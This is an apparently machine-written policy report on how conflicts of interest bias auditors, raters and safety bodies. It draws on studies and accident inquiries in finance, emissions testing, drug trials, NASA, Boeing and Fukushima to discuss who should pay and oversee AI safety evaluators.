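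This result depends on investors wanting accurate information, as people deciding what to pay for an asset usually do. An AI company's existing shareholders may prefer a quick release to a candid audit. Letting shareholders instead of managers choose the auditor might therefore make financial accounts more honest without doing the same for safety reports.

### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

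Auditors may also come to see a question the way their client does, without intending to mislead. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States five hypothetical problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

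That difference is modest, but the auditors were under only modest pressure, since the client was imaginary and nobody earned more by approving the accounts. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias."

Moore and colleagues also asked some auditors to work out their own answer before judging the company's, but this made no significant difference. Outside reviewers of an AI company's risk report usually start from the company's own assessment, and this one test gives little reason to expect that having them form their own assessment first would help much.

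In a second experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same file about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on its price, then gave the experimenters a private valuation that was supposed to be impartial. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of eight professors.

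The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Some of these agents received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped that their client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the bias in their private valuations. This is only weak evidence that pay is unimportant, because the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and the $3 bonus may have been too small to make people try hard. The evidence is clearer that a flat fee did not make the agents impartial.

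A third experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. The average bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their clients and $3.5 million among the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where auditors changed their behaviour quickly once their incentives changed. One likely reason is that an auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, while someone valuing a company may believe a biased figure. Also, under Gujarat's new system the plant was no longer the auditor's client, whereas Moore and colleagues' agents still worked for a buyer or seller even when their fee was flat. An AI developer that pays its auditor a flat fee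 has removed the reward for a favourable result, but the auditor still works for the developer.

### When advisers disclose the conflict

Disclosure is a common response to conflicts of interest, partly because it lets the adviser keep the arrangement that creates the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. In their experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, students estimated the value of six jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received a written suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, but others earned more when it was high.

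The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested $16.48. Those with an interest in high estimates suggested $20.16 when the estimator didn't know about the conflict of interest, and $24.16 when a note in large bold type disclosed it.

The advisers also wrote down their own best estimates and could earn money for accuracy. The difference between their advice and these estimates shows how much they exaggerated. Advisers with no conflict stayed within a dollar of their own estimates. Those with a hidden conflict added $3.32, and those with a disclosed conflict added more than $7.

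Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has had fair warning. Listeners usually discount the advice too little to correct for the bias. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggested figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggested figure.

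*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again studied how disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate and makes them feel freer to mislead. The six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it. Once they knew what the adviser stood to gain, some felt obliged to help the adviser get it.

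Other studies are less pessimistic. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) respond that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

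A regulator that reads many reports from the same evaluator, and can punish misleading ones, is in a better position than a student guessing the value of a jar's contents. But even an expert reader can't work out how far to adjust a result just from a note that the developer paid for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of AI audit includes standard disclosure of conflicts of interest, and these experiments suggest that disclosure alone gives readers little protection.

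### Experts hired by opposing sides

Hiring a critic to check the developer may introduce a bias in the other direction. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* adds that the fee was $400 and that each expert spoke to a lawyer for about 15 minutes.

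Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defense. Their scores were about three points higher on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits scored from 0 to 40. The largest difference between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big given that the experts received only a flat fee and a short conversation.

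Studies of real trials had found that experts' opinions tended to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers choose their experts, so they may pick people who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* discusses this problem. Murrie and colleagues avoided it by choosing which side each expert would believe had hired them. They found that being hired can bias some experts even when lawyers have not picked them for their views.

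According to Pacific Standard, the researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could compare them with other people's, but the experts still did not recognise their own bias.

The bias was smaller when scoring left less room for judgement. Palo Alto University notes that the gap was wider on the PCL-R, which relies on clinical inference, than on the Static-99R, a more structured risk assessment tool. This is a reason to ask AI evaluators to settle their scoring rules before they know the results.

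Murrie and colleagues' findings also limit what a regulator can expect from the opposed investigators in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, whose rivalry gives each a reason to search harder. Both sides in the experiment had the same files, so neither had to search for evidence, yet they still drew different conclusions. Opposed investigators may therefore be more useful for finding evidence than for judging how serious it is. If a company pays outsiders for each way they find around a model's safeguards, the outsiders can hand over the exact prompts for someone else to try. But their opinion of how dangerous the flaw is deserves as much caution as the developer's opinion that it is harmless.

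### From smokestacks to AI models

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other industries. Their back-checks worked because a second team could return to the same pipe or chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with the first. A second team could check some AI audit results in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, another team could run the same requests on the same version of the model. It could also inspect the logs to see whether the first team ran all the tests it reported. These checks would catch invented test results, the AI equivalent of invented pollution readings.

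Much of an AI audit consists of judgements for which there is no agreed measurement, such as whether a model would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tested. A second team can offer only another opinion, which is a weak basis for accuracy bonuses like those in Gujarat. The experiments on company valuations and offender scores suggest that bias is also hardest to remove from such judgements.

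Rechecking in Gujarat also had the advantage of large numbers. Plants in the new system submitted 327 audit reports over two years. The researchers could average an auditor's errors over several pollutants and, in the second year, compare the accuracy of the system's 27 audit firms. With only a few frontier AI developers and qualified evaluators, a regulator would have trouble telling a dishonest auditor from an unlucky one. It also couldn't look for a suspicious cluster of results just below a limit, as the researchers did with particulates.

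A regulator could instead test auditors on cases where it knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. For an AI audit, someone outside the audit firm could train a copy of a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether the auditor finds it. This would show whether auditors were looking properly and reporting what they found. However, an auditor who suspected a test might take more care than usual, and the method would work only for flaws that someone knows how to plant.

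Random assignment would also need adjusting. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it would for a team that has to understand a developer's internal systems. But a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the developer, and Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that a flat fee would not prevent the bias this can cause.

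More honest audits may also do little to change developers' behaviour unless someone acts on them. In Gujarat, only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, because they were likely to face severe penalties. An AI developer has a similar reason to fix a serious fault its auditor reports only if a regulator, customer or insurer would penalise it for not doing so.

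## What data from ratings and inspection markets show

The Gujarat trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at once, in a single industry. Data on credit ratings, factory audits, car inspections and drug trials cover far more cases, and in some of them only the payer or the number of rivals differed. But nobody assigned those differences at random, so other factors could explain each result.

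### Bonds and factories with a different payer

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In the early 1970s, the two main American rating agencies stopped charging investors for ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed four years later, in July 1974. In between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this period to test whether the rating depends on who pays.

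Jiang and colleagues studied corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings cut interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

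S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality. The average therefore understates the change where S&P had most to gain or investors most needed a candid opinion. Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out causes that affected all bond ratings, such as the state of the economy, but not other changes at S&P around the same time, including better information from issuers that had become its customers.

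Clothing, electronics and toy brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, but sometimes the factory or its agent pays for the audit instead. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times and adjusted for how many audits the factory had already had. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid (5.9 instead of 6.5).

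That gap looks small compared with the one in Gujarat, perhaps because the factories had less say over who audited them. The same company did every audit in the data, so no factory could lower its count by switching to a more lenient firm. The 8 percent is therefore closer to an estimate of the effect of payment alone.

However, brands nearly always decided who paid for the audit, and their reasons may also have affected the number of violations recorded. If they tended to pass the cost to factories that were improving, the figure overstates the bias. Short and colleagues' interviews gave no sign that brands did this. A bigger limitation is that nobody recounted the violations, so the data can't show how many the auditors missed even when the brand paid.

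### Customers who can go elsewhere

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars, because motorists want a pass and satisfied ones may come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that motorists whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

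Each additional inspection station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so each additional station led to a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Busy districts differ from quiet ones in many ways, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether the effect appeared where there was a motive and an opportunity to cheat.

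| Tests | Change in pass rate for each added rival (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, harder to manipulate | About 0 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Stations that test only their own fleet | No increase |

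The difference between older and newer cars is the most persuasive of these results. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer just before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take substantial driving to complete. Cars from 2001 onwards may pass with only one self-check incomplete, while older cars are allowed two, so the trick works less often on newer cars. A general difference between busy and quiet districts would probably also appear among the newer cars.

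Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

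Sweden tried to remove conflicts of interest from roadworthiness testing by barring inspection firms from doing repairs or any other business, though they can compete on price. A state-controlled company had a monopoly until July 2010, when the market opened to private firms, and by August 2015 the number of stations had grown from around 190 to 422. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, analysed 22.5 million tests from those years and found that stations with more local competition were more lenient, despite the ban on other business.

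An earlier version of the study, in Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, estimates that one more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. This is well above the New York figure, although the two studies defined a local market differently. To separate the effect of competition from other local differences, Habte and Holm compared each station with itself over time and used local population to predict its number of rivals. The estimate would be too high if growing towns also had better-kept cars in ways the data missed.

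Their explanation applies even to stations that don't do repairs. An owner whose vehicle fails has to pay a second fee and make another trip, so owners prefer stations where failure is less likely. An AI evaluator that sells only evaluations could face the same pressure from a developer deciding whom to hire next year.

### Drug trials and the results nobody publishes

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a review of this funding in 2017. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared trials with and without industry money. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

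Industry-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely than independent studies to report that the sponsor's product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

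The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. An auditor who follows every procedural rule may therefore still produce results biased towards the client.

The review could not settle whether money changed the results, because companies may pay for trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing the drug with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that others funded.

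Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. The manufacturer's involvement added 0.17 standard deviations to an average advantage of 0.35, so the percentage is large partly because the average difference between drugs in a trial is small.

Most of this effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered in advance, Oostrom could find results for only 23 percent. Trials were also more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. Oostrom estimates that including the missing trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by 50 to 90 percent, depending on how many results are missing and what they show. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained almost none of the effect, although sponsors may have designed trials to their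 advantage in ways the data don't record.

If this is right, the published record can be misleading even when every trial in it is honest. A developer could produce the same effect by commissioning ten evaluations of a model from honest evaluators and releasing only the three most favorable.

Registration makes missing results easier to spot. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Oostrom finds a smaller sponsorship effect after that date and among registered trials. Registration may explain only part of the difference, because attitudes to openness were changing in the same years and a 2007 law required companies to report results.

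### What restrains an auditor whom the client pays

Reputation, which DeAngelo expected to keep large audit firms honest, does so only if the people who choose the auditor value accuracy. Motorists in New York wanted to pass, so stations with a reputation for strictness lost customers. S&P's ratings rose in 1974 even though it had investors' trust to protect.

Ratings may be less biased when informed readers can check them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies for investors who were paying for the ratings. Participants leaned towards whatever suited the paying investor's position, so a rating is not necessarily neutral just because the issuer doesn't pay for it. They did this less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice. Safety evaluations of AI models have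 few readers who could spot a lenient one.

Fines and the loss of a licence deter firms that expect to stay in business long enough to face them. In New York, 40 percent of new inspection stations stopped testing within a year, and another 34 percent stopped the year after. New stations with no rival nearby were a little stricter than established ones, but as the number of rivals grew, their pass rates rose about four times as steeply as those of established stations. A young AI evaluation firm that needs its first contracts may be in a similar position.

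Rotation is meant to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 4 percent fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5) when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so the difference is less likely to come from familiar auditors being sent to better factories. The researchers recommend rotating staff regularly.

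Their data also suggest that rotation could reduce the number of violations reported. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. By their estimates, a team whose longest-serving member has five years at the company reports roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member has one year. Replacing a familiar veteran with a newcomer could therefore do more harm than good. Some managers of auditing firms also said that auditors who already know a factory finish sooner. Both drawbacks of rotation would probably be greater in frontier AI, where experts are scarce.

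Rotating individual auditors also doesn't remove the audit firm's own interest in the client. Some rules require companies to change the firm itself. California's greenhouse gas regulation, for example, makes companies change their verification firm every six years. The factory data come from a single audit firm, so they can't show whether changing firms works better than rotating individuals.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Because these changes were introduced together, it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Vehicle testing provides separate evidence on two of them.

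Sweden's ban on repairs by inspection stations resembles the limit on consulting. Competition still made inspectors more lenient under the ban, so removing side business did not remove the pressure to be lenient. The ban may still have helped, but no Swedish stations were allowed to do repairs, so there was no group to compare against.

State audits in New York did not cancel the effect of competition among car testing stations. The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010. Together with customer complaints, these led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Stations with more rivals nearby still passed more cars, though cheating might have been far worse without the audits. The stricter rule on self-checks does seem to have cancelled the effect of competition for newer cars, by leaving mechanics less room to manipulate the test.

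Inspection has worked better when inspectors repeated the original measurement, as they did in the Gujarat back-checks. An AI regulator that reviewed only an evaluator's paperwork would be using a weaker kind of inspection.

### The case for letting clients pay

Client-paid reports can be lenient and still useful. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the years when Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about the change than Jiang and colleagues did. Agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting default than agencies that still charged investors, and warned of it earlier. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The paper attributes this to companies sharing private information with the agencies they hire. On that view, some of S&P's higher ratings after 1974 corrected earlier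 ratings that had been too low.

The paper also found that differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings were associated with narrower gaps between buying and selling prices for bonds, which usually means that traders are less uncertain. This is weaker evidence than the record on defaults because, as *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out, regulations and investment rules now refer to ratings, so a rating can move the market even if it contains no information. Likewise, if a law rewarded AI developers for holding a safety certificate, investors would care about the certificate even if it revealed nothing about safety.

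Either better information or favouritism could explain the rise in S&P's ratings. Private information would help an agency most with riskier bonds, so a rise found partly among those bonds fits both explanations. The link between the rise and higher fees is harder to explain by better information, unless the fees paid for more thorough analysis.

Data from other markets support a modest version of the defence. Auditors paid by factories still reported about 90% as many violations as auditors paid by brands. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the issuer-pays model has consistently produced accurate ratings, and asks whether it could inform safety certification for new products.

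The harm done by a lenient report depends on how readers use it. If an agency raised every rating by the same amount, investors could still tell safer bonds from riskier ones. A regulator that uses a fixed pass mark has a bigger problem, because even a small upward shift lets borderline cases pass. The decision to release an AI model usually depends on a fixed pass mark too.

The bond evidence also leaves open whether the benefit depends on the issuer paying the agency. Issuers shared more information because they had a contract with the agency, but a regulator could order an AI developer to give the same access to an auditor paid by someone else.

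### Few clients and no settled test

All these studies suggest that raters and inspectors are more lenient when the client pays them or can go elsewhere, but the size of the effect is hard to apply to AI. A New York garage that fails a car risks losing one customer among hundreds, while an evaluator of frontier models might risk a third of its income. S&P's ratings rose where the expected fees were higher, which suggests that the bias grows with the money at stake, but none of the rating or inspection markets in these data has as few clients as frontier AI evaluation.

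The vehicle data suggest that competition among just a few evaluators could be enough to make them more lenient. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a station's first nearby rival had about three times the effect of an average one. Governments considering several competing IVOs would need to ask whether developers could choose the most lenient.

A more basic difference is that the studies could detect leniency only because a standard already existed. New York's test has a defined pass mark and the factory auditors used a common list of violations, but AI evaluators often have neither. In New York, competition had its effect on cars whose results mechanics had more room to influence, so AI tests with looser standards might produce more bias than any of these studies measured.

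They would also make the bias harder to see. Oostrom's estimate of 49 percent covers trials that compared the same drugs, but Oostrom also found that companies chose weaker competitors to test their drugs against. An AI developer can make a similar choice when it decides which version of a model an evaluator may test, for which dangers and for how long. Comparing how strictly different evaluators marked the same test would not reveal that influence.

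## What accident inquiries found about dependent safety bodies

Accident inquiries can show what happened inside an organisation when someone had a doubt and didn't press it, because investigators read internal emails, interview staff and work out who could overrule whom. Data on ratings and inspections show only average leniency over thousands of cases. Several of the best-known inquiries examined a safety body that took no fee from a client but depended on the people it checked for its budget, staff or information, or for the final decision.

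### Safety staff on the shuttle programme's budget

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but programme managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

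The shuttle programme paid for safety engineers at NASA's field centres out of its own budget, so a programme with less money bought less safety work. The board said this meant that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one manager represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. He advised the programme and also ran headquarters' safety review before each launch, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

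The programme also controlled the technical rules and could grant waivers from them. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick.

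During *Columbia*'s flight, safety staff sat on the teams that discussed the foam strike but said very little. The board attributed this to their lack of expertise and resources independent of the programme. They couldn't run detailed analyses of their own, so anyone who objected had to argue against people with more data. Engineers were expected to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but they didn't have the images that might have shown this.

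NASA's safety staff lacked proof of a problem because their dependence on the programme had limited what they could find out. In the economic models, by contrast, the supervisor has proof and decides whether to hide it. An AI developer's safety team could be limited in the same way as NASA's staff if product managers set its staffing and computing budget, even if nobody ever asked it to change a finding.

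NASA had received this criticism before. It set up a safety office at headquarters after the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, but the office made policy and gave advice while the programme kept control of the safety work. In 1990 Congress's auditors called for NASA to centralise funding for its safety organisations.

The board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving headquarters' safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

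The board had three models in mind. The US Navy's reactor programme, whose director serves for at least eight years, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy's submarine safety programme separated the people who set technical requirements from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the Air Force, reported failure rates of 2.9 percent for launches it had verified and 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

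That last comparison is weak evidence. It came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and military and commercial launches differ in many ways besides who checks them. The Navy's record is more impressive, but besides adding an independent checker, its reactor programme made the engineers who owned the technical requirements responsible for safety, so they had expertise and authority as well as separate funding.

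### How NASA's technical authority fared

NASA adopted much of this plan. By 2005, it had created a separately funded technical authority and given its safety chief financial independence and direct authority over shuttle safety staff, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which NASA had set up to check its progress, concluded that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

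Seven of the group's 26 members disagreed about how much had changed. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (2005), Crippen, Daniel and colleagues warned that judging the recommendations one at a time overstated what had been accomplished. Harwood (2005) reported in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* that they blamed poor leadership for continuing cultural problems and a loss of engineering rigour.

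NASA revised the arrangement about a year after introducing it, but kept the engineers' funding and careers independent of the projects they check. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that the agency funds these engineers separately and that engineering managers, not project managers, sign their performance appraisals.

A launch decision in June 2006 tested the reform. NASA's engineers worried that foam covering some metal fittings on the fuel tank could break off and damage the shuttle *Discovery*. They classed the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected the foam to cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reports that the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both declined to support the launch. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to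 go ahead.

Both men wrote on the readiness certificate that they opposed launching but would not object further, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue. Griffin said that NASA had to take some risk with the vehicle to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010.

*Discovery*'s safe return is weak evidence about who was right. If "probable" meant even odds over 100 flights, and every flight carried the same risk, the chance of disaster was about 0.7 percent on any one flight and about 11 percent over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned.

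In *The Role of Governance*, Griffin later cited the decision as proof that the system worked, because a serious disagreement had reached the top of the agency. This was an improvement on 2003, when engineers' worried emails never reached the managers running *Columbia*'s mission. But the reform gave objectors only job security and a hearing, not a veto. The technical and programme chains of command both still ended with Griffin, who was responsible for the schedule as well as for safety.

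Griffin defends this arrangement by arguing that engineers will pursue perfection regardless of cost, while programme managers are under pressure to deliver, so someone has to weigh the two. A technical authority with an absolute veto and no responsibility for delay might approve very few flights. But whoever weighs the two sides needs some protection from schedule pressure too, and the reform provided none.

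A more recent case suggests that separate technical authorities can coexist with strong pressure to launch. In June 2024 NASA sent two astronauts to the space station on a test flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and NASA had not yet certified. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily could not dock. NASA had seen thrusters fail on two earlier uncrewed flights and had accepted the risk without fixing the underlying problem.

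NASA released its Starliner investigation in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), witnesses believed that managers in the programme "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Some thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe instead of Boeing having to prove it was safe, the same reversal that the *Columbia* board had criticised. One root cause was a culture in which NASA accepted more risk to get two successful suppliers of crew transport. Another was a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft.

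Separate funding for some engineers did not change what counted as success for the managers around them, and it couldn't supply information that NASA had never required Boeing to provide. The doubters eventually prevailed on one question, whether the astronauts should return in the capsule. NASA brought it home empty and left them on the station for months.

NASA commissioned the Starliner inquiry itself and blacked out many technical details in the report, some of them at Boeing's direction. The *Columbia* board, by contrast, had decided its original charter tied it too closely to NASA and insisted on its own staff, budget and records. Jared Isaacman, the NASA administrator who presented the Starliner report, had flown twice with Boeing's rival SpaceX, although SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that investigators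 finished it before he took office.

### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work because it doesn't have enough specialists to check every component itself. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives. They act for the FAA when they approve a design, but Boeing pays and promotes them, and in 2009 it also took over the job of selecting them, which the FAA had done until then.

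The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly after a faulty sensor reading.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA's delegation to Boeing had created conflicts of interest. Business Jet Traveler reported that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but never passed them to the FAA, and that Boeing made no adequate design change. In a Boeing survey that year, about two in five of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

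Boeing also controlled what information the FAA received. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed a response within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and the rules did not require it to.

The representatives' pay can explain only part of what went wrong. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts had government salaries and had reached their own conclusions, but their managers had the final say. Hiring more independent experts wouldn't fix this problem unless the regulator also protected their decisions.

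A committee appointed by the transport secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. Air travel had also become much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, gave the FAA a say over who may serve as a representative, banned managers from interfering with representatives, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. In 2024 an expert panel that the law had set up reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that made retaliation harder. But the law had left pay with Boeing, and the company still influenced the unit members' salaries and their ranking for layoffs. The panel thought Boeing could use either to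 punish them.

### A nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two sides of the ministry, so a strict inspector could later end up working for people whose plans he had delayed.

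A commission appointed by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings on the Fukushima nuclear accident. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, it called the accident "manmade" and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator. The commission attributed the failure to the organisations and rules involved, not to the competence of particular people. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it also described the regulator's relationship with TEPCO as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control.

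The emergency centre near the plant had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. In February 2009 a different ministry from the regulator's own, one that reviewed how well government programmes worked, warned that the building was not fit for high radiation. The regulator took no concrete steps to install filters, and staff had to abandon the centre during the accident.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. A no-return rule is meant to stop its staff from going back to offices that promote nuclear power. This separates staff from their former employers more directly than the cooling-off periods proposed for AI auditors, since an official who can't return has less reason to please a former employer.

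The new authority has been stricter. It made utilities meet tougher standards before restarting reactors, and in November 2024 it formally rejected a restart for the first time, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. But the old ties to the economy ministry remain. By 2022, officials who had started their careers there held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat. In February 2023, when the commissioners voted on new rules for running reactors beyond 60 years, one voted against and complained of being rushed to meet a political timetable.

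### Breast implants and a certifier the maker paid

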